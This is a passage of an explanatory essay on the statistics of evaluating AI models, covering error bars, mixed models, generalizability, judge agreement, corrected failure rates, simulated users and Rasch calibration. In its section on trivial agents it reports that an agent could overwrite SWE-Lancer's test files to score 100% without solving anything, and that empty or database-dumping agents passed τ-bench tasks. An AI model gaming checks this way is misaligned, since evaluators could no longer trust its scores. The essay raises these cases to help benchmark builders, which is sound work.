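|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 0.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 0.2 points | 3.0 points |

Repeated runs soon make the score on these 500 items very precise, but they cannot replace fresh items. A common mistake is to enter five runs of 500 items into the ordinary margin-of-error formula as 2,500 results. The resulting margin of 1.6 points is wrong both for accuracy on these 500 items and for accuracy on the wider set of items they represent.

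NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains that with one run per item, the ordinary interval is right for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of similar items. A developer checking that an update has not made a model worse on a fixed test needs only benchmark accuracy. The bank needs generalized accuracy because its customers' requests will differ from the developer's 300.

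Benchmark builders rarely draw items at random from a list of all possible items, because no such list exists. They write what they can, or collect what is easy to get. The interval around generalized accuracy therefore describes a population of items like the ones they gathered. No formula can establish that this is the population users care about, so someone has to argue for it.

### Mixed models

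Keller and colleagues also recommend a different way of analysing results, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). In a simple version, the chance *p* that model *j* gets item *i* right depends on the model's ability *θ* and on how easy the item is, *b*:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j + b_i$$

A model with an ability of 1.39 has an 80% chance of success on an item of average difficulty (*b* = 0) and a 35% chance on a hard item (*b* = −2). The analyst treats the *b* values as random draws from a wider population, which allows conclusions about items outside the benchmark. Engineers in defence testing use the same method to generalize beyond the few days on which they observed a system, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*.

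The NIST researchers tried the method on simulated data and on 22 commercial models, using GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model hardly changed the accuracy estimates, but it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, with or without repeated runs. It also estimated each question's difficulty. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the commercial models, and question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for those models.

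The models scored roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Splitting the variance showed that they were more consistent from run to run on any given question in the table task than in the logic task, but varied more between questions. An evaluator who wants a tighter estimate should therefore put relatively more effort into new questions for the table task and into repeated runs for the logic task.

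The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, for instance about the shape of the distribution of item difficulties. If these assumptions are badly wrong, the interval may be too narrow. NIST's summary notes that the method offers some ways to check them. The talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness* argues for such models more bluntly. It describes Anthropic's 2024 guidance on error bars, which uses large-sample standard errors, as statistically correct but "very myopic", given that generalized linear models are half a century old. For a single score on 500 independent items, though, the simple formula is adequate and anyone can check it. A mixed model is easier to justify when an evaluation combines several models, repeated runs and groups of items.

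### How much of the variation belongs to the models

Error bars show how precise a score is, but an instrument's ability to tell models apart also depends on how much the models differ. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, covers both. Its first analysis, the G-study, splits the variation in scores into parts due to the models, benchmarks, prompts and other factors. The second, the D-study, projects how reliable the average score would be with more benchmarks or prompts. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses this theory to find out whether an audit of the brands that language models recommend needs more repeated queries, more models or both.

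In the simplest case, every model takes the same *n* benchmarks, and the coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}/n}$$

The error term measures how much the models' relative standing changes from one benchmark to the next. If the model variance is 4 and the error variance is 6, one benchmark gives a *G* of 0.40 and an average over six gives 0.80. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses thresholds of 0.80 for decisions about individuals and 0.70 for decisions about groups. A low *G* can mean that the models are too similar to separate. One of the paper's measures reached only 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, not because the raters disagreed.

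*G* also reflects only relative standing. Anyone applying a fixed threshold, like the bank with its unsafe rate, needs a separate index of dependability, which also counts variation that raises or lowers all scores together. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, reports both measures.

Gringras applied the theory to safety. Six leading models took four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, the programs that organise a model's work, which produced 60,112 scored answers. These are the shares of variance in the individual safe-or-unsafe outcomes:

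| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model and benchmark in combination | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold and benchmark in combination | 1.5% |
| Model and scaffold in combination | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Remainder | 77.6% |

The remainder is large because single yes-or-no outcomes vary a lot from question to question. The benchmark's 15.1% mostly reflects that some benchmarks are harder than others, which would not change a ranking of models. The second and third rows are more worrying because differences between models that hold across benchmarks account for less of the variance than differences that depend on the benchmark.

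Gringras ran the generalizability analysis on each model's average safety rate under each condition, leaving out one model with missing data. *G* was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Expanding the design to eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the projected value only to 0.51. If the error keeps shrinking at that pace, reaching 0.80 would require more than 40 benchmarks.

With five models, however, the estimate of *G* is unreliable. It changes to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and to 0.00 on the data before exclusions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study as evidence of near-zero generalizability, a stronger claim than the October 2026 version supports. The wide interval does support Gringras's conclusion that the data do not justify using one combined safety score to approve or block a model.

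### Test setup

The 0.5% for scaffolds is small because it averages over effects that cancel out. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task among several copies of a model and then combines their answers. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Map-reduce changed scores partly because, when it split up a multiple-choice question, most of the copies never received the answer options.

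GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is an even clearer case. It scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to the ARC Prize results in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize uses 55 games for commercial models, so the ordinary formula gives a margin of at most about 12 points for the 70.3% score. This is an upper limit because game scores lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot vary more than pass-or-fail results with the same average. A correctly calculated error bar on the standard result would therefore have excluded the score that the same model got with the other setup.

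The setup also affects how much the new model appears to have improved. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in the other, so the new model gained 7.6 points in the first and 0.1 in the second, where there was almost no room to improve. ARC Prize reports that in the September tests of GPT-6 Astra, the adapted setup was 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) on games solved in both setups.

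Evaluators should report results for each setup separately, because a setup is usually a choice. Averaging the two results into a single score of 85% would make no sense. Averaging suits conditions that vary in use and that nobody wants to measure, such as the exact wording of a request, so evaluators should average over several prompt wordings.

Some apparent setup effects are bugs. Gringras found a 48-point gap between two commercial agent frameworks on a factual test. The scoring program looked for a single capital letter as the answer, and in longer replies it had picked up the pronoun "I". Gringras found the error by reading the raw outputs side by side, and fixing it cut the gap to 15 points. Testing more items would only have narrowed the error bars around the wrong figure.

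### Consistency of agents

Repeated runs matter most for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, because a different early choice can change all the later ones. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises research by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran each task five times and, over more than 500 benchmark runs, measured consistency, robustness to changed conditions, the ability to predict failure, and the severity of errors. The researchers call these properties together the agent's reliability, which differs from an instrument's reliability because a sound instrument can accurately show that an agent is erratic.

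Two agents can both score 70% but differ in reliability. Suppose the first always completes the same 70% of tasks and always fails the others, while the second has a 70% chance of success on every task. A single run per task would not distinguish them, but over five runs per task, the first succeeds every time on 70% of the tasks and the second on only about 17% (0.7 to the fifth power). Users can also avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, which they can't do with the second because it may fail on any task.

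Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton found that the same agent, given the same task under the same conditions, often produced different outcomes. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they cover few benchmarks. The findings also predate the current models. Wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, distorted some results by making agents look overconfident when they were right. Predictability scores improved for almost all agents when the researchers restricted the test to tasks with verified answers.

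### A minimum reliability report

The Princeton researchers want evaluators to publish the variance across runs for each task and the effect of changing prompts and conditions. NIST asks them to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating. A reasonable minimum would combine these requests with the corrections for related items and paired comparisons, though this is not an established standard. The entries below are invented and extend the 500-item example.

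| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Accuracy on the wider population of such items |
| Items | 500, in 100 groups of five; writers worked from a topic list |
| Score and 95% margin | 80%, plus or minus 5.0 points, computed from group averages |
| Consistency | Five runs per item: 73% of items always right, 12% never, 15% mixed |
| Prompt wording | 77% to 82% over four wordings |
| Test setup | 80% with the standard setup, 88% with the vendor's memory settings |
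| Smallest detectable difference | About 4 points between two models, paired |
| Checks for bugs | Two people read 50 raw outputs from each setup |

An instrument that combines several benchmarks into one score should add *G* and its interval.

The main objection to repeated runs is cost. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on the single run behind GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% score, so five runs would have cost about $130,000. But repeating a random sample of ten games would give a rough estimate of run-to-run variation for a fraction of that. If an evaluator hasn't measured this variation, the entry should read "not measured" so that readers don't mistake a missing figure for a small one.

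## Evidence about scorers and simulated users

The error bars around the bank's 4% are calculated as if the LLM judge marked all 300 answers correctly. If it passed some unsafe answers or flagged some safe ones, the rate is wrong, and testing more requests would not show by how much. Users of the score therefore need evidence about the judge. When a language model plays the customer in a test conversation, they need evidence about that model too.

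### Why raw agreement misleads

The most common evidence is a comparison with people. Human raters label a sample of responses, and the builder counts how often the scorer gives the same label. Suppose a person and a scorer each call 90% of 1,000 responses safe, and they agree on 91% of them:

| | Person: safe | Person: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Scorer: safe** | 855 | 45 |
| **Scorer: unsafe** | 45 | 55 |

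An agreement of 91% sounds good, but a scorer that called everything safe without reading it would agree with the person on 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If both raters had called 90% of responses safe at random, they would have agreed on "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and on "unsafe" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), or 82% in all. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieved:

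$$\kappa = \frac{0.91 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.5$$

For the scorer that always returns "safe", chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 90%. Its actual agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is 0.

The table also shows that the first scorer flagged only 55 of the 100 unsafe responses, so its sensitivity, the share of unsafe responses it flags, is 55%. Its specificity, the share of safe responses it passes, is 95% (855 of 900).

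Kappa cannot replace these two figures, because it also depends on how common unsafe responses are. A scorer with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% has a kappa of 0.85 if half of the responses are unsafe, 0.70 if 8% are, and 0.25 if 1% are. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) give a similar example with 100 medical notes in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*. A judge misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms, so it agrees with clinicians on the other 90. It has caught 90% of the unsafe notes if there are 50 of them, but none if there are only five. They want builders to publish the full table of counts, from which readers can calculate every other statistic.

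### Statistics for other rating designs

Cohen's kappa fits only one design, in which the same two raters put every item into categories. In *Measurement Without Validity*, published in August 2026, William Caban of the software company Red Hat matches other designs to other statistics:

| Design | Statistic |
|---|---|
| The same two raters, categories, every item rated | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more raters, categories, the same number of ratings per item | Fleiss' kappa |
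| Three or more raters using an ordered or numerical scale, or any design with missing ratings | Krippendorff's alpha |
| The same two raters, continuous scores, every item rated | Intraclass correlation |

Fleiss' kappa allows the raters to change from item to item. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can count large disagreements more heavily. On a five-point scale, for example, it can count a 1 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5, while the ordinary kappas treat both alike. The intraclass correlation has several forms, and Caban recommends the one for absolute agreement, which falls if one rater consistently gives higher marks, even when both rank the items identically. None of these statistics suits repeated runs of a single judge, because there is no second rater to agree with.

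Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 report no chance-corrected statistic. He separately lists five papers that give only raw percentage agreement, so the number without a chance correction may be 31. He chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, and five of the 55 contain no rating study, so the share is weak evidence about the field.

Caban's broader finding, that about 80% of the papers omit the statistic or use an incomplete or unsuitable one, is less certain. Three language models independently coded the same papers. Caban and the models agreed well on which statistic a paper used (alpha of 0.834) but much less on whether it was misused (0.549), and their four estimates of the misuse rate ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations the models gave as evidence did not appear in the papers.

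### Which people, and how well they agree

A scorer's agreement with people is hard to judge without knowing how well people agree with each other. Caban cites a study by Gurram in which two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.835 with each other. The best automatic scorer, a single GPT-4o-mini judge, reached only 0.567 with people. A panel of three models reached 0.432, and a program that searched for matching text reached 0.049.

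Low agreement between human labellers undermines any comparison of an instrument with their labels. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) presents an instrument that checks whether software changes come with suitable tests. The target, set in advance, was at least 80% agreement with human labels on each of four measures, but the instrument reached only 4% to 60%. The two people who labelled the 25 reference cases also agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa of 0.154, so the labels were too unreliable to show how far the instrument fell short.

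Raters may agree with one another without measuring what a benchmark is meant to measure. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The same LLM judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the others, so they were not answering at random. The benchmark compares the systems that wrote the summaries, but the crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with the system. The experts' ratings did distinguish between systems.

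The experts saw one another's scores before a second round, which gave them an advantage in consistency. Narayanan claims only that the two panels are not interchangeable, not that the experts were right. A builder who reports agreement "with humans" should therefore say which humans, what instructions they had and whether they worked independently.

Judges and people also have to be scored against the same target. Averaging several people's ratings removes some of their individual noise, so a judge compared with an average has an easier target than a person compared with one colleague. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports the size of this effect on a rubric for whether answers met a task's requirements. The judges' average correlation with individual people was 0.418, below the 0.474 between people. Against the average of three people, it rose to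 0.519, which would have made the judges look better than humans. Holding out one rater avoids this problem, because both that person and the judge can then be scored against the average of the remaining raters.

### Agents that do nothing

The scorer that labels everything "safe" is a trivial comparator, which shows what score a method with no ability can get on an instrument. Agent benchmarks need one as well. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returns empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks on τ-bench, which tests customer service agents.

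The cause was a set of deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent should refuse them, so the scorer checks that the booking database has not changed, and an agent that does nothing also passes. A second trivial agent printed the entire database, which also passed tasks where the scorer only looked for certain text in the reply. That agent scored 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks.

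Real agents often did worse than the empty one. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on 50 of the airline tasks, with scores from 10% to 54%, and at least seven scored below the empty agent's 38%. A score of 30% could come from an agent that solves many of the possible tasks but wrongly acts on the impossible ones, or from one that solves few possible tasks but correctly leaves the impossible ones alone. A lower score than the empty agent's therefore does not show that an agent has less ability. Reporting the two kinds of task separately would distinguish these cases.

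Zhu and colleagues examined ten agent benchmarks and found flaws in the tasks of seven and in the scoring of seven, including incomplete tests in the coding benchmark SWE-bench. In SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. Because these scorers are programs that return the same result every time, measuring agreement between repeated runs would not expose the errors. In a checklist for benchmark builders, the researchers recommend comparing results with those of trivial agents and, where the scorer is a language model, documenting its accuracy, consistency and agreement with people.

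### Labels that the builder has not used

Builders often improve a judge by rewriting its instructions until it agrees with a set of human labels. Agreement on those labels is then likely to be higher than agreement on new responses, so the final check needs labeled responses that nobody used for tuning.

A judge's results can depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of AI systems that write medical notes, in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. They recommend freezing the model version, prompt and rubric before the check begins. Once the results from a held-out set start to guide revisions, the set becomes another tuning set.

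The people who label the sample should not see the judge's verdicts. In a mammography study, wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. The sample must also include responses the judge passed, because people who review only flagged responses can find false alarms but not missed failures.

### Correcting a rate for known errors

Once a builder knows a scorer's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the rate it reports. Suppose a scorer with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of a model's responses as unsafe. If the true unsafe rate is *π*, the scorer correctly flags 0.90*π* of all responses and wrongly flags 0.05(1 − *π*). These add up to 0.12. Solving for *π* gives

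$$\pi = \frac{0.12 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.07}{0.85} \approx 0.082$$

The true rate is about 8.2%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 82 are unsafe, and the scorer catches 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the 918 safe ones, so more than a third of its flags are false alarms. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to LLM judges. The raw rate is too high when failures are rare and too low when they are common, and for this scorer the switch happens at a true rate of one in three.

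When failures are rare, the result depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | True rate behind an observed 12% |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 10.3% |
| 0.95 | 8.2% |
| 0.93 | 6.0% |
| 0.90 | 2.5% |
| 0.88 | 0% |

A builder who estimates specificity from 200 safe responses knows it only to within about 3 points, and the error bar has to include this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty from the test and from the human labels. Suppose the builder tested 1,000 responses and had people label 200 safe and 50 unsafe ones. A simple version of their formula gives a margin of 4.1 points around the 8.2%, about twice the 2.0 points that the ordinary formula gives for the raw 12%. Testing ten times as many responses would reduce the 4.1-point margin only to 3.4, while collecting four times as many human labels would reduce it to 2.9.

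Correcting the bank's 4% with the same sensitivity and specificity gives an estimated true rate of minus 1%. A negative estimate can arise by chance, or because the scorer raises false alarms less often on these answers than on the ones people labelled. Either way, a scorer that wrongly flags 5% of safe answers is too inaccurate to measure a rate of about 4%.

The correction assumes that the scorer has the same error rates on the labelled responses and the tested ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models without justification. Suppose the scorer flags 12% of responses from each of two models, but its specificity is 0.95 on the first and 0.92 on the second, perhaps because the second model adds warnings that resemble harmful detail. The true rates are then 8.2% and 4.9%. The paper also notes that corrections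 become unstable when a judge is weak. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, the correction divides by 0.20, which multiplies any error in the raw rate by five.

### Simulated users

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer with a goal, such as returning an order, and talks to the agent until the matter is closed. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) used GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer.

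| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations between 1.2 and 3.5 points. The first and last rows differ by almost 9 points, as much as many competing agents differ from each other, even though the agent was the same throughout.

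The researchers then replaced the simulated customer with people on 18 retail tasks. They had run each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and picked three tasks at each level of success, from zero to five successes. This made the simulated average 50%, close to the agent's 45.2% success rate with participants from the United States. But the success rates at each level differed by about 15 points on average. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

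Selection may explain part of the first gap. Five failures in five attempts at a task probably reflect bad luck as well as difficulty, so results on that task would tend to improve on any repeat, even with the same simulated customer. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%.

The simulated customer also represented some people better than others. The average gap between simulated and real results was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rate was also lower for the second group (39.4%, compared with 50.6%), so a company that relied on the simulation could overlook the customers its agent serves worst.

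Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 people and 31 simulated users on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models acting as users, up to 77.8% of the time. These simulated users gave all their details at the start, stayed polite and rarely complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and four models trained specifically to imitate users did not close the gap with people.

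The people in both studies followed a script for a small fee, and real customers with their own money at stake may behave differently. The studies are still good evidence that a simulated user needs its own validation. Zhou and colleagues suggest running most tests with simulated users and repeating a smaller set with people, chosen to cover each domain and a range of difficulty. The builder then reports whether agents rank the same with people as with simulated users. Agreement between several simulated users cannot replace this step, because most of them made the tests too easy in the same way.

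Checking whether the simulated user breaks its rules takes less work. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent and catches cases where the user invents facts, or reveals information or ends the conversation too early. It does not measure how closely the user resembles a person.

### Multiplying the losses

Errors in tasks, simulated users and scorers can all affect one score. Caban proposes to combine them by multiplication:

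$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

Here *V*₁ is the validity of the tasks, *V*₂ is the match between simulated and real users, and *V*₃ is the agreement between the scorer and an independent reference. If an evaluation loses 30% at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third, the product of the three values is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.42. Caban advises against using scores for important deployment decisions when the product is 0.50 or less.

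The product is a heuristic, as he says himself, and has not been proved as a mathematical bound. The three factors are different kinds of quantity. A kappa of 0.5 does not mean a scorer preserves half of anything, and the same scorer's kappa can range from 0.25 to 0.85 depending on how common failures are. Errors can also offset each other, for instance if an easy simulated customer raises the success rate and an overly strict scorer lowers it.

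Caban could not complete the calculation for any of the benchmarks he tried. Most use a program as the scorer, so there is no second rater and *V*₃ is undefined. He also sets *V*₁ for τ-bench's retail tasks at 0.62 because the do-nothing agent passed 38%, but that result came from the airline tasks. The agent passed 6% of the retail tasks, which would give 0.94 and raise the product of the first two factors from 0.55 to 0.83. The formula is useful for showing that a good scorer cannot make up for bad tasks, but its output is too fragile to serve as a pass mark, and the three kinds of evidence can be reported separately without losing any information.

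Caban also proposes minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha that rise with the consequences of a mistake: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety, bias or risk, and 0.80 for scores used to decide on deployment or legal compliance. For simulated users, he suggests an intraclass correlation of at least 0.70. The 0.67 comes from Krippendorff's guidance on analysing texts, and Caban describes the 0.70 for simulated users as a round number just above it. All of these minimums are conventions, and nobody has derived them from the consequences of a wrong verdict.

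The same scorer can also pass a fixed floor on one test set and fail it on another. With two raters and a large sample, alpha is almost identical to kappa, so the scorer with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would pass the 0.80 floor if half the responses were unsafe and fail it if 8% were. A regulator would do better to set minimums for sensitivity and specificity, and use alpha mainly to check that the human raters agree with each other. Caban cites a study in which three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies about mental health had an alpha of −0.203, which is worse than chance. He rightly concludes that such a result calls for defining the rated property better rather than lowering the floor.

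### Certifying a scorer without human labels

Human labels cost money, and people hardly agree on some questions. To address this problem, Yuming Huang and colleagues offer three "certificates" in place of human labels in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, which uses LLM judges to rate how well models give emotional support. The first is agreement between judges from different model families, with an alpha of 0.91. The second is replication of the findings by other judges. The third is that the instrument ranks older and newer models in line with their known capabilities.

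Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, take a similar approach for a public agency in Norway that has to choose the safest of several models without a Norwegian safety benchmark. One model plays the user and another judges the conversation. The researchers compared ordinary models with versions altered to remove their tendency to refuse. With reliable judges, a random run of the ordinary model scored higher than a random run of the altered one 89% to 100% of the time. The choice of tested model explained more of the variation in scores (a partial share of 0.52) than the choice of simulated user (0.28) or judge (0.25). Scores also stabilized over ten runs, but some of that stability is automatic because the researchers compared smaller sets of runs with the full ten that included them.

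Critics reply that judges may agree because they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula that discounts related items in a benchmark also works for related judges, and gives the number of independent votes:

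$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would predict fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity is some evidence that a verdict is correct, but far weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would be. One weakness is that a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, where the human majority label is doubtful. The models are also well behind current ones.

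Mukherjee and colleagues found that how well judges agree with people depends on what they are rating. Five judges and three people per item rated answers in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did (correlations of 0.356 and 0.357), but their correlation with people was only 0.207, or 58% of the human level. That percentage was 66 for hallucinations and 88 for whether an answer met the checkable requirements of its task. Agreement between judges is thus fairly good evidence where an answer is verifiable but poor evidence on matters of taste or culture, where builders would most like to do without people.

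This counts against the first certificate of Huang and colleagues, since emotional support is subjective. The second adds little because, as they acknowledge, it uses the same panel of judges. Their own comparison with human ratings gave a correlation of only about 0.40, or 0.15 by a method that handles tied ratings better. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) offers a further warning from the same field. Two judges from different companies, both using the standard rubric, scored within one point of each other 93% of the time on a ten-point scale. Yet when one of them used a stricter rubric, the results showed that the standard one had inflated scores on 10 of 19 measures.

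Recovering a known ordering is a better test because judges with shared errors can fail it, but it is easy to pass. A program that only searched for refusal phrases would also separate ordinary models from those that never refuse, without measuring harm. The five safety benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared could all identify models that never refuse, but they ranked the models in the middle differently. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their checks show only that the instrument responds to the tested model rather than to noise, and that domain experts still have to establish whether the score reflects safety in actual use.

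The critics' position also has a gap, because human labels cannot settle whether a scorer is right when people cannot agree. Human labels can be as poor as those in the VeeReview study, and one of Narayanan's two panels would have certified a judge that the other would have rejected.

A tester can plant a known error in a correct response and check whether the judge notices it. The tester already knows the right answer, so no rater has to supply it, and the test reveals mistakes that all judges share. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study that did this with medical notes. Eight judge designs detected added or altered facts well, but could barely tell an intact note from one with a fact removed. Measuring only agreement between the judges would have concealed this weakness. The method works for faults that someone can define precisely, such as a missing instruction to seek emergency care,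 but much less well for faults such as a lack of warmth.

Label-free checks are therefore good at rejecting a scorer. A scorer that cannot separate a safe model from an altered one, or that misses planted faults, is unfit whatever people think of its other verdicts. Passing these checks justifies a trial and perhaps a rough comparison of models, but not quoting an unsafe rate, because none of them measures sensitivity and specificity on real models' responses. The Norwegian agency could get a first estimate of both by having two people who know the field independently label a few hundred of the judge's verdicts, without building a whole labelled benchmark.

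## Calibrating the scale of scores

A score of 80% describes a model's performance only on the items it answered, even if the scorer graded every answer accurately. Easier items would raise the percentage and harder ones would lower it. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 than on the semi-private ones, and neither result is more truly the model's score.

Calibration in the psychometric sense removes this dependence by putting the difficulty of items and the ability of models on one scale.

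### The Rasch model

The simplest item response model bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the chance of a right answer as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})}}$$

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly, because 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹) = 0.73. On an item of difficulty 2, its chance is 27%. The formula is the simple mixed model from NIST's report, written with difficulty in place of easiness.

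The scale also shows how misleading gaps between percentages can be. The two models below are one unit apart in every row.

| Difficulty of the items | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |
| 0 | 73% | 88% | 15 points |
| 2 | 27% | 50% | 23 points |

Someone who saw only the easy test would think the models were almost equally good.

To estimate the difficulties, an analyst needs a table of which models got which items right. Take two items with difficulties *b*₁ and *b*₂, and a model with ability *θ*. The chance that it gets only the first item right is proportional to *e*^(*θ* − *b*₁), and the chance that it gets only the second right is proportional to *e*^(*θ* − *b*₂), with the same constant. Dividing one by the other removes the ability:

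$$\frac{P(\text{only item 1 right})}{P(\text{only item 2 right})} = e^{\,b_2-b_1}$$

If 30 models get only the first item right and 10 get only the second right, the second is harder by about the logarithm of 3, or 1.1 units. If the Rasch model fits, this comparison works whether the tested models are strong or weak. A program estimates all abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. The answers determine only the differences between these values, so the analyst must choose a zero point, such as the average difficulty. An item that every model gets right or every model gets wrong has no finite difficulty estimate.

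The same mathematics shows which items are most informative. The standard error of a model's ability is 1/√Σ*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its chance of success on each item. This error is 0.2 with 100 items at the model's level, but 0.75 with 100 items that are four units easier. A test that picks each item to suit the model's estimated ability can therefore be much shorter. The Stanford AIMS Lab cites research in which 50 items chosen this way matched the decision accuracy of thousands.

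### Fit checks and the models behind the data

The Rasch model assumes that all items separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. A two-parameter model instead gives each item its own slope. Both fit AI benchmark data well, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab, but individual items can still fit poorly. If strong models tend to miss an item that weak models get right, the answer key may be wrong. In research the lab cites, up to 84% of the items flagged by statistical checks of this kind had real faults, including wrong keys, ambiguous wording and grading bugs.

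A fit check can also show that error bars are too narrow. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks from the research organisation METR. A statistical model that treats repeated runs as independent predicts that all of an AI's runs on a task will have the same outcome about 60% of the time, but the observed rate was 83%. Extra runs on a task therefore carry less information than the independence assumption implies.

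School examiners can calibrate an item on thousands of pupils, but AI evaluators may have only a few dozen models. If 25 models each have a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, the standard error of its difficulty is 1/√(25 × 0.25), or 0.4, and the 95% margin is 0.8. If the models come from five families of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, they count as only about 11 independent models under the earlier discount for related items. The margin then grows to about 1.2, which is more than the distance between the two models in the table above.

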